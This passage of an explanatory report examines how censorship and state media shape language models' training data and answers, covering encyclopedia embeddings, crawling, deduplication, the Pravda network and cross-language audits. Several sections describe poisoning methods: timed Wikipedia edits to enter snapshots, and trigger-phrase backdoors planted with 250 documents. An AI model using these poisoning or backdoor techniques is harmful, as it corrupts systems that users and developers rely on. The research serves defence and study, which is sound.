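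2. They chose two lists of positive and negative words. One reflected themes in party propaganda, with words for stability and prosperity against words for chaos and decline. The other came from a general dictionary of approving and disapproving words.
3. They shifted and rescaled each set of vectors so that distances in one were comparable with distances in the other, and dropped words that appeared in only one.
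4. They calculated how much closer each tested word was to the positive words than to the negative ones.

The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a tested word *t*,

score(*t*) = average cosine with positive words − average cosine with negative words

Suppose "democracy" has an average cosine of 0.30 with the positive words and 0.20 with the negative words in Wikipedia's vectors. Its score is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. If the averages in Baidu Baike's vectors are 0.22 and 0.25, its score there is −0.03, so "democracy" is closer to the negative words and further from the positive ones in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia.

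To compare a whole category, the researchers subtracted Wikipedia's average score from Baidu Baike's and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. This gives an *effect size*. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative number here means that Baidu Baike's associations were less favourable:

| Category | Propaganda words | General words |
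|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06 |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Collective action, such as protests | −0.66 | −0.09 |
| Social control | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Surveillance | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Communist Party | 1.05 | 1.39 |
| Historical events | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| People the party praises | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| People the party denounces | −0.91 | 0.50 |

Baidu Baike's associations were much more favourable to the Communist Party and less favourable to democracy than Wikipedia's. Vectors from *People's Daily* differed from Wikipedia's in broadly the same way. But the effect for historical events was small, and with the propaganda words it could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence about political ideas than about history.

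The results for people the party denounces contradict each other. Yang and Roberts think Baidu Baike contained too little text about these people to produce reliable vectors. The method measures how an encyclopedia describes a subject, so it works badly when censors have removed the subject altogether.

### Effects on a headline classifier

The researchers next tested whether these associations would affect a program that labels news headlines as positive or negative. Companies use such programs to recommend articles and predict share prices.

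The researchers labelled 5,000 ordinary Chinese headlines by hand and trained classifiers on the clearly positive and negative ones. They represented each headline as the average of its words' vectors. The training headlines and labels stayed the same, and only the source of the vectors changed. They did this with two simple statistical classifiers, naive Bayes and a support vector machine, and with TextCNN, a small neural network. They then tested all the classifiers on more than 12,000 headlines containing the politically sensitive words from the first experiment.

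Overall accuracy was almost the same with either encyclopedia. TextCNN, the best of the three models, labeled 82.8% of examples correctly with Baidu Baike's vectors and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had a slight reason to choose Baidu Baike.

The mistakes differed, however. On headlines about freedom, the classifiers that used Baidu Baike gave lower scores, by 0.13 with naive Bayes, 0.06 with the support vector machine and 0.04 with TextCNN. Headlines about collective action showed nearly the same pattern. On headlines about people the party praises, all three gave scores 0.06 higher. On headlines about historical events, the differences were tiny and inconsistent. The bias against freedom was smallest in the most accurate classifier, so a modern model trained on Baidu Baike may not show an effect as large as naive Bayes did.

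In one headline, Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. People labeled it positive, as did the naive Bayes classifier with Wikipedia's vectors, but with Baidu Baike's vectors the classifier labeled it negative. A headline about "Communist tyranny" and the truth about China's part in the Korean War got a negative label from people but a positive one from the classifier with Baidu Baike's vectors. The classifier also made mistakes with Wikipedia's vectors, such as labeling a headline about whether freedom was to blame for cancel culture as positive when people had labeled it negative.

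Yang and Roberts could not separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias, such as their size and choice of topics. They treat Chinese-language Wikipedia as the closest available approximation to an uncensored Baidu Baike. The approximation is imperfect because the block has also affected who writes for Wikipedia. People in mainland China need a VPN to contribute, so Wikipedia's editors are probably more likely than Baidu Baike's to live elsewhere, and they might describe democracy differently even if neither site were censored.

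## From web page to training corpus

After a government rewrites a page, a new model may learn the old wording, the new wording or both. This depends on when crawlers visited the page, which copies the developer used, and how the developer removed duplicates and low-quality text.

### Crawls, snapshots and lists

A *crawler* is a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds. Common Crawl releases a new crawl of roughly 2 billion pages about once a month, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). DFRLab is a disinformation research lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. When the crawler returns to a page that has changed, the new crawl saves the new wording and older crawls keep the old wording. A developer who uses only recent crawls gets only the new wording, while one who uses many years of crawls gets both. If the owner changes the page twice between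 visits, no crawl contains the first revision.

Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site and publishes regular snapshots instead. A snapshot of current articles has one version of each, so it includes a revision only if an editor made it before the snapshot and nobody had reverted it by then.

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads whatever is at those addresses that day. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked one such dataset, a 2018 collection of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million files were identical to the originals. Many of the rest may have changed harmlessly, for instance because a website compressed them. A developer who downloads a changed file gets the new version, with no sign that an old one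 existed.

The researchers recommend publishing each address with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Any change to the file changes its hash, and the developer's program then discards the file. This keeps out honest corrections as well as rewritten material. Most of the datasets they studied were image collections, but a text corpus such as FineWeb includes the text itself, so the wording is already fixed when a developer downloads it.

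### Deduplication and filtering

Suppose a page had its old wording in 40 crawls and its new wording in the next 10, and nothing else on the page changed. A developer who combines all 50 crawls could end up with any of these results:

| How the developer removes duplicates | Copies with old wording | Copies with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Only within each crawl | 40 | 10 |
| Exact copies, across all crawls | 1 | 1 |
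| Near-copies, across all crawls, after a small edit | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Near-copies, across all crawls, after a complete rewrite | 1 | 1 |

The effect of removing near-copies is hardest to predict when an edit is small. When Russian officials changed "reunification" to "voluntary reunification" in a textbook, most of the surrounding text stayed the same, so a program could treat the two versions as copies and keep only one. Which one it keeps depends on how it orders or selects copies, not on which is more accurate. A complete rewrite is different enough that the program keeps both versions.

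The number of copies matters because models recall frequent facts better. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared versions of a model saved at six points in its training and found that, in every language tested, a fact's frequency in the corpus strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. If a corpus contained 40 copies of the old wording and 10 of the new, a model would probably learn the old wording better.

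Developers leave in more duplicates than they intend to. For *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) searched several public corpora for copies of Wikipedia articles. In C4, whose developers had removed repeated three-sentence passages, the researchers found two documents that differed only in spacing. In RedPajama, they found exact duplicates that should have been removed. Other copies differed only in citation numbers.

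Quality filters usually accept both the old and new wordings of a page, or reject both. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) points out that filters aren't designed to catch plausible contradictions of established facts. But a revision can affect the result if it also changes the page's style or length. Rewriting a page in the style of an encyclopedia can raise its score above FineWeb-Edu's threshold. If an agency empties a page, the new version will fail, leaving only the old one in the corpus.

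A government can also add text to pages it doesn't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines comment sections and other public discussion areas on websites. It introduces HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much of the text planted there survives crawling and filtering. This estimate is a better measure of the risk than the number of comments posted, since many may never reach a corpus.

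### Why a corpus can be older than its cutoff

Developers often announce a *cutoff*, the date after which they collected no more text. Cheng and colleagues showed that a model with a 2023 cutoff can have learned versions of documents from several years earlier.

They took about 5,000 of the most edited articles on English Wikipedia and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well each model predicted the opening of every version. The measure is *perplexity*:

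perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8. A lower number means that the text is more predictable to the model, usually because it resembles the training data. The researchers averaged the results for each month, leaving out the most extreme 2.5% at either end, and called the month with the lowest average the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia.

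Models trained on the Pile, an older public corpus, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia snapshot. Its developers had included that snapshot three times. RedPajama had a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2023, but the model trained on RedPajama best matched articles from 2019.

To find out why, the researchers matched the copies of Wikipedia articles in RedPajama to the monthly versions they most resembled. Over 80% were versions from before 2023. The corpus had one recent Wikipedia snapshot, but also many older copies from Common Crawl, some of them duplicates. Even recent crawls contained text that was years old. The developers of another corpus, RefinedWeb, excluded Wikipedia's own website, but copies of its articles on other sites still got in, and a model trained only on RefinedWeb best matched versions from around January 2020.

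These results come from heavily edited articles and from models released by early 2024. Results may differ for an obscure article with few copies elsewhere. The problem also seems to affect revised pages more than new ones, because in tests on New York Times articles grouped by publication date, the models matched their stated cutoffs.

The delay can preserve a distortion as well as an accurate account. Croatian Wikipedia's description of Jasenovac as a "collection and labor camp" could remain in a corpus long after the article improved. A developer can counter this by including multiple copies of the preferred snapshot, as the Pile's developers did. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

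If both versions survive, a model can learn both and still usually give one of them. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as a new head of state or company chief. In 4% to 10% of the cases where the model could produce the newer name, depending on the model, it favoured the older name when asked a plain question but the newer one when the question included a date. In a further comparison of ways to correct these errors, adding a date such as "As of 2024" recovered the newer name 61% to 81% of the time.

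A date is less likely to help a model with history than with facts that change, such as who heads a government. Each leader's name is correct for some year, but the number of people killed at Jasenovac was the same in 2019 and 2023. Only an encyclopedia's account of it changed, and a question about the camp gives a model no reason to prefer the account from either year.

### Short-lived edits in Wikipedia snapshots

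A false edit that lasts only an hour can stay in training data permanently if a snapshot includes it. Carlini and colleagues, who first estimated how often this could happen, concluded that someone who made a well-timed edit to every English Wikipedia article could get about 6.5% of the edits into a snapshot before other editors reverted them.

The researchers searched 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit records for comments that editors typically leave when they reverse a change. They made no test edits of their own. About half of the reversals came within five minutes, but roughly a third took more than an hour.

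The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedia editions were more exposed than the English one. Corpora in smaller languages often rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so this exposure matters more than the percentages suggest.

The 6.5% estimate is for edits timed to get into a snapshot. It does not mean that 6.5% of Wikipedia is false, or that ordinary vandalism gets in that often, since edits made at random times rarely do. Carlini and colleagues left out two of Wikipedia's main protections, limits on how fast people can edit and blocks on IP addresses, and they say these would make such a high rate unlikely. But they also assumed only one attempt per article, and somebody who kept trying might succeed more often on a few chosen articles.

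The researchers proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in a random order over a longer period, so nobody could predict when it would copy a particular one. Spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles, since editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, about a tenth of that period. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply any reversals that trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. The researchers told Wikimedia about the weakness before publishing, and its staff acknowledged it.

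Neither defence helps against a false account that editors leave in place for years, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia. Both defences also work less well in small editions, where few people check edits.

Even a successful edit may have little weight in a large corpus. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of Olmo 3's training mix, so even if edits reached 6.5% of that text, they would affect less than 0.003% of the mix. A similar edit could matter a great deal in a corpus built mainly from one small-language Wikipedia.

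### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network is another name for Portal Kombat, the pro-Russian websites that VIGINUM exposed in 2024. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the network's main English-language site and found only 37 in the whole archive in November 2024. A year later there were about 40,000. The site makes crawling easy by providing a *sitemap*, a list of its pages, as many ordinary websites do.

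Even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it. DFRLab argues that they will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters important to Russian foreign policy. This is possible for subjects that few other sites cover, but the page count alone isn't enough evidence, because the pages can only affect a model trained on the crawl if developers select them and keep them after filtering.

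DFRLab used a *memorization test* to find out whether state-linked text had reached a model. It gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. DFRLab chose this large model because Meta had not tuned it to follow instructions. Tuned chatbots are harder to test this way because their training discourages them from simply continuing a text.

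The model had a cutoff of December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test it on them. Instead it tried material from other operations:

| Source | In Common Crawl | Memorization test |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian broadcaster RT, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger's site "Reliable Russian News" | Nearly 10,000 pages | No match found |
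| Glassbridge news pages | Page shells with no article text | No match found |
| A press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN | Ordinary readable text | Almost word for word |

The RT article repeated a false claim about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. DFRLab thinks the model memorized the article because Common Crawl had saved it so often. This fits the finding that models are more likely to memorize repeated text, but other websites may have copied the article too, and Meta's own selection of text is not public.

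DFRLab did not establish why the test found no trace of Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian influence operation. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the corpus may have contained too few copies of each article for the model to memorize any. A failed memorization test doesn't rule out the second possibility, since a model can learn a claim from a text it cannot reproduce.

Glassbridge is a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Their news sites use JavaScript code to load each article after a browser opens the page. Common Crawl saves the page's HTML without running this code, so it saved no article text from any of the pages that DFRLab checked. Any website built this way has the same problem, including a museum's or a survivors' group's. Putting the text directly in the HTML could do more to get an independent account into training data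 than publishing more pages.

Press releases on Glassbridge sites did not depend on JavaScript. One promoted a CGTN documentary about the Iraq War, timed for the war's twentieth anniversary and an American summit on democracy. The model reproduced the release nearly word for word and gave the film's correct title. Companies send press releases to many sites at once, so the model may have learned this one elsewhere. The test shows that the model had learned the text, but not how it would answer a question about the war.

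### Chatbots that search the web

The best-known figure about the Pravda network measures chatbots' answers, not the contents of their training data. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that they debunked the claims in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

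Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure a few weeks later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 14 of those came from Gemini. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of these used the links to support a false claim.

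The difference comes partly from the questions asked. All 34 citations came from narrow questions, such as whether a Russian missile had killed NATO generals in the city of Sumy, and none from broad ones, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing them all, and counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. But The Decoder's breakdown has a separate category for debunked claims, so the last criticism is hard to assess without NewsGuard's full data. Alyukov and colleagues' own audit is also limited, because it used only 13 different questions, asked eight times each.

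Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, Pravda pages may be most of what it finds. The researchers see little sign that the network targets these gaps, because it republishes pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered them. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without targeting them, so someone who asks about a little-known village or a local massacre may still get an answer drawn from Pravda pages.

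Neither audit shows that a model learned anything from Pravda in training. Both audits tested chatbots that could search the web, and NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating their "retrieved data". Researchers would have to turn search off or use a memorization test on a newer model to distinguish what a model learned in training from what it found through search.

Claims can also enter a training corpus indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia articles cited Pravda sites. If an editor adds a claim from one of these sites to an article, a corpus that includes a later Wikipedia snapshot can contain the claim even if the developer excluded every Pravda page.

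### What the 250-document study tested

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents were enough to change how a model behaves, even in a very large corpus. DFRLab cites this as evidence that a small number of documents can compromise a model's answers, but the experiments did not test answers to factual questions.

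In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which a rare trigger phrase came before random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it, but 100 documents were too few to produce this behavior. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text.

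Larger models needed no more of these documents than smaller ones, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much text. The researchers found the same pattern when a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switching, which suggests that a full retrain may not always be the only remedy, contrary to DFRLab's claim.

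A model can learn what follows a trigger phrase without unlearning anything, because hardly any other document in the corpus shows what should follow it. But a well-known historical event may appear in thousands of accurate documents, and a false account has to outweigh them whenever someone asks about the event, without any trigger. Anthropic also cautions in its summary of the study that the result may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

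Experiments on facts suggest that the amount of competing text affects which version a model gives. Churina and colleagues gave small models further training on true and false versions of 52 facts. When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. That rose to 27% to 33% when half the new text was false, and to over 55% when at least 90% was. The shares of false text don't count what the models had read in their original training, so they can't be applied directly to a whole corpus.

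Adding more documents also has diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model with 8 billion parameters on 40 false facts. The model's belief rate rose from 0.08 with one document per fact to 0.28 with 100, but only to 0.32 with 500. With 250, the rate would still have been below 0.5.

Models can still learn false facts during pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) used a corpus in which 0.1% of the text favoured false comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas. The effect lasted after they tuned the models as chatbots. But that 0.1% was 100 million tokens, nearly 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. They did not try smaller amounts for false facts, so the minimum could be much lower.

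The number of accurate pages matters too, as it did for the individual Capitol defendants. If 10,000 accurate pages describe a massacre, 250 false ones make up 2.4% of the total, but if only 25 accurate pages describe it, the same 250 make up 91%.

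## What text from controlled media does to a model

Most experiments on planted text use gibberish or simple false claims. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined text that a government had put into circulation. Their *Nature* paper reports six studies of material ranging from a training corpus to commercial chatbots' answers. Nearly all the questions they asked models concern current politics, such as whether China is an autocracy or whether its elections are fair, so the studies are much better evidence about how models describe governments than about how they describe the past.

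Five of the six concern China. The researchers collected two sets of *state-coordinated media*, meaning news text that the state has scripted or selected. One set has 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. Both commercial and party newspapers printed these articles, so a list of state publishers would miss many of them. The other set has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

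### Official wording in a web corpus

The researchers first searched for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has about 189 million documents. They split each document into every run of five consecutive words and measured how many runs it shared with each state-coordinated article. If no run repeats within a document, the measure is

similarity = shared runs / √(runs in the page × runs in the article)

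If a page with 400 runs and an article with 100 had 40 in common, they would score 40 / √(400 × 100) = 0.2, the lowest score that counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. For pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that in 85.6% of them one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source, and the other judged that this was true of 94.8%.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football and the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

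Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. A biotech company's website supplied 1,892 matching pages, more than the news site owned by Urumqi's city government. This may help explain why Li and colleagues, who counted pages by publisher in other corpora, put state media at only 0.2% of Chinese pages.

Most of the matches share passages with an official article rather than reprinting it, often on a page that combines several unrelated texts. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official language is probably a more common cause than newspapers printing scripts. A critical page that quotes an official statement at length could also match.

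The paper also reports that CulturaX contains about 41 times as many matching documents as documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the same researchers, repeats the figure. But the figure compares official wording found anywhere on the web with pages from a single website. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording the same way they had searched for the state's, the ratio fell to about 12.

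### Phrases that commercial models complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested five of the companies' models for memorization. They chose the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese text in CulturaX. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the real one.

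They counted a phrase as memorized if

number of character changes needed / length of the longer text < 0.4

For a 20-character ending, a continuation could have up to seven wrong characters and still pass. The models completed between 3% and nearly 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the general phrases.

The researchers chose phrases that were repeated often, so these percentages don't measure how much state media the models have memorized. A model could also have learned a stock phrase from a speech or a foreign news report without training on the newspaper article. To reduce this problem, they repeated the test with three-sentence passages from widely reprinted scripts, which are harder to explain as stock phrases, and the models could reproduce some of those too. This is good evidence that some scripted articles were in the training data, though it doesn't show that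 the articles changed the models' answers to political questions.

### Further training on scripted news

To test whether such text can change answers, the researchers gave an existing model more of it:

1. They took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned from very little Chinese text.
2. They continued its pretraining separately on three kinds of Chinese text. One was scripted news. Another was unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The last was general text from CulturaX with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media.
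3. They saved a version of each model after every 6,400 examples, up to 64,000.
4. They tuned every version, and the original, on the same 6,706 instructions, nearly all in English.
5. They asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o then judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China.

After only 6,400 scripted examples, the further-trained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Each example had at most 512 tokens, so the training used no more than 3.3 million tokens, a tiny amount for pretraining. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less.

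The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show the difference after 64,000 examples:

| Further training | Answer, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|
| None | China is an autocratic country |
| General Chinese text | China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | China is not autocratic and has a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | China is a democratic country that reflects "people's democracy" |

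Not every answer follows this order. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the model trained on unscripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval. The one trained on general text called the elections fair and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party.

The experiment shows that scripted news can make a model more favourable to a government, and that the topics it covers don't fully explain the effect. It can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, because Llama was trained on the scripted news last, and later text tends to have more influence. Llama had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could counteract the news, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

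The effect of the further training became smaller when the researchers translated the tuning instructions into Chinese, so a company that tunes its model thoroughly in Chinese might get a weaker effect. The main results still held when the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

The 80% figure is the share of answers that became more favourable, and it doesn't measure how much they changed. A model that praised China slightly more in 80 answers out of 100 would get the same score as one that reversed its opinion in those 80.

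### Why the language of the question matters

Training on scripted news changed Llama's answers most in Chinese. The effect carried over strongly to Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and to Japanese. It was weaker in Korean and weaker still in languages such as Spanish and Russian.

The likely reason is that some languages share tokens. Japanese uses many Chinese characters, so training that changes what a model predicts after those characters can also change its answers in Japanese. English questions use mostly different tokens, and the model's answers to them draw more on English text. Training on one language can still affect answers in another, and Llama's English answers about China became somewhat more favourable.

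This suggests a way to test commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. If official Chinese text has influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language, so that nine research assistants could compare the two answers in one language without knowing which was the original. The assistants chose the answer that was more positive about the leader, institution or country the question asked about. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% on questions about other countries.

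The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of 828 questions. The answer in Chinese was more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o judged the OpenAI models and Opus judged the Claude models, so each judged some of its own answers, but adjusting the results to match human judgements changed them very little.

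Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, but showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. This counts against the models simply being more polite in Chinese. Chinese state media could explain the difference, but so could ordinary Chinese writers who view Russia and North Korea more favourably than English writers do.

Some of the questions were about historical leaders, including Mao, Stalin and Churchill, but they called for judgements, such as whether Mao did more good than harm, rather than facts, such as how many people died in a famine. A model could rate Mao more favourably and still give an accurate death toll. Yang and Roberts did test words for historical events in their experiment with Baidu Baike, but found only a small effect on them.

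### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions may differ from what people ask chatbots, so Waight and colleagues examined WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing them. They estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations began with a request about Chinese politics. In about half of these, users asked for text such as a school essay or a work document, and in 30% they asked for information or an opinion.

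The researchers then repeated the language comparison with 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. But Xi and the party are among the subjects that official media control most tightly, so the gap may be smaller on other political questions. People who agree to share their conversations, as WildChat's users did, may also ask different things from those who don't.

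Users often ask the chatbot for essays, and people who never used the chatbot may read them. A reader cannot tell that a sentence in a classmate's essay came from an official script.

### Thirty-seven countries

If controlled media make a model's answers more favourable in a country's own language, the effect should be larger in countries with less press freedom. The researchers tested this in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. Text in such a language is likely to reflect that country's media. The 70% threshold excludes languages such as Arabic and Spanish, which many countries share.

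Researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country, in its own language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. In countries with less press freedom, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than answers in English. In countries with the most press freedom, answers were about equally favourable in both languages, or slightly less favourable in the national one.

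The countries in the lowest category of press freedom were India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. India is an electoral democracy, so the comparison isn't simply between democracies and dictatorships.

The pattern was similar when the researchers compared against Spanish instead of English, and when they used other measures of media freedom. It mostly disappeared when they asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages. This suggests that answers in the languages of less free countries aren't just more positive about everything, although they were somewhat favourable to China.

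The result is a correlation across only 37 countries. Countries with less press freedom may also differ in wealth, how many people write online and how popular their leaders are. The questions also varied somewhat between countries, because GPT-4o chose the politicians to ask about and named no opposition leaders for Vietnam or Turkmenistan. However, the researchers report that the pattern held for different types of question.

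Official text other than propaganda can also have this effect. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, the researchers found signs that public health bodies influence how models answer in a country's language. Following the official text is helpful in that case, since parents usually want their own country's schedule.

### Repeating the tests on newer models

The models in the paper were old by the time *Nature* published it, so the researchers repeated several of the tests for a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page compares Chinese and English answers from nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese than in English. A panel of six models judged the answers, which is better than using one model from the same company.

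*Cross-National Audit*, another page on the site, reports that the link with press freedom also persists in newer models, but the researchers handled refusals differently there. In the paper, they sent refusals to the judge along with other answers, and a refusal usually lost to a real answer. Refusals in Chinese therefore made the language gap look smaller, and refusals in English made it look larger. On the website, they left out any question that a model refused in either language.

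This tests the content of the models' answers more fairly, but it removes some of the most sensitive questions. In the comparison between countries, it removed 33.6% of questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2.5% for GPT-5.5, so the models' results are based on different sets of questions.

*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models completed more of the state phrases than older models did, but some of the increase may come from the method rather than from greater memorization. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones. They counted the best match anywhere in a model's output, so a longer output had more chances to match.

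### Other explanations for the language gap

Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive, but they argue that state control of the media best explains all six. This is a good explanation, but others could account for part of the gap.

Many people in China may write favourably about their government because they mean it. In the Llama experiment, scripted news had a stronger effect than the same amount of general Chinese text. But commercial models probably train on far more general text than scripted news, so the general text could still influence them more overall.

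Censorship is another possible cause, because it removes criticism and can leave mostly favourable text even if no official wrote any of it. *TildeOpen LLM* makes this point about Russia, where the law effectively bans disagreement with the state's position on LGBT rights, making Russian web text on the subject one-sided. Filtering out state media wouldn't remove this kind of state influence from training data.

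The same question can also mean slightly different things in two languages. The Communist Party uses the Chinese word for "democracy" to describe its own system, so a model that learned the word from Chinese text may apply it more readily to China. A model might also answer differently in Chinese because a question in Chinese suggests a Chinese reader.

The studies are strong evidence that the language of a question changes how models describe governments, and fairly strong evidence that media control contributes to this. They are weaker evidence that scripted news in particular is responsible. The researchers say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in this way.

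### Refusals and guardrails

A developer's decisions after pretraining can also make a model's answers more favourable to a government. The developer can add a *guardrail*, a program that checks questions and answers and blocks those that break the developer's policy, or tune the model to refuse.

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, try to tell these apart by the form of the response. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages, and sorted the failures to answer:

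| Response | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An error message | A guardrail |
| The same refusal, word for word, to many questions | A guardrail |
| A refusal in varying words | Tuning, or the model lacks the information |
| An answer that omits something at least 80% of models mention | Tuning, gaps in the source text, or a short answer |

The two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and both sometimes gave identical refusals. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini, with its standard safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them, so a count of refusals alone would have made it look open.

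The test for omissions is less reliable than the test for refusals. Its standard is what most models' answers include, and most of the models were Western. In the part about crimes, the same item appeared in enough models' answers for only nine of the 57 people born in China.

A model's refusals can also come from its training text. Ahmed and Knockel (2024), cited by Noels and colleagues, found that Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not when asked in Traditional Chinese. A rule against discussing those topics would probably cover both scripts. The difference is consistent with the influence of text written under mainland censorship, though it doesn't separate the effect of propaganda from that of deletion.

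### Requests that differ only in the place

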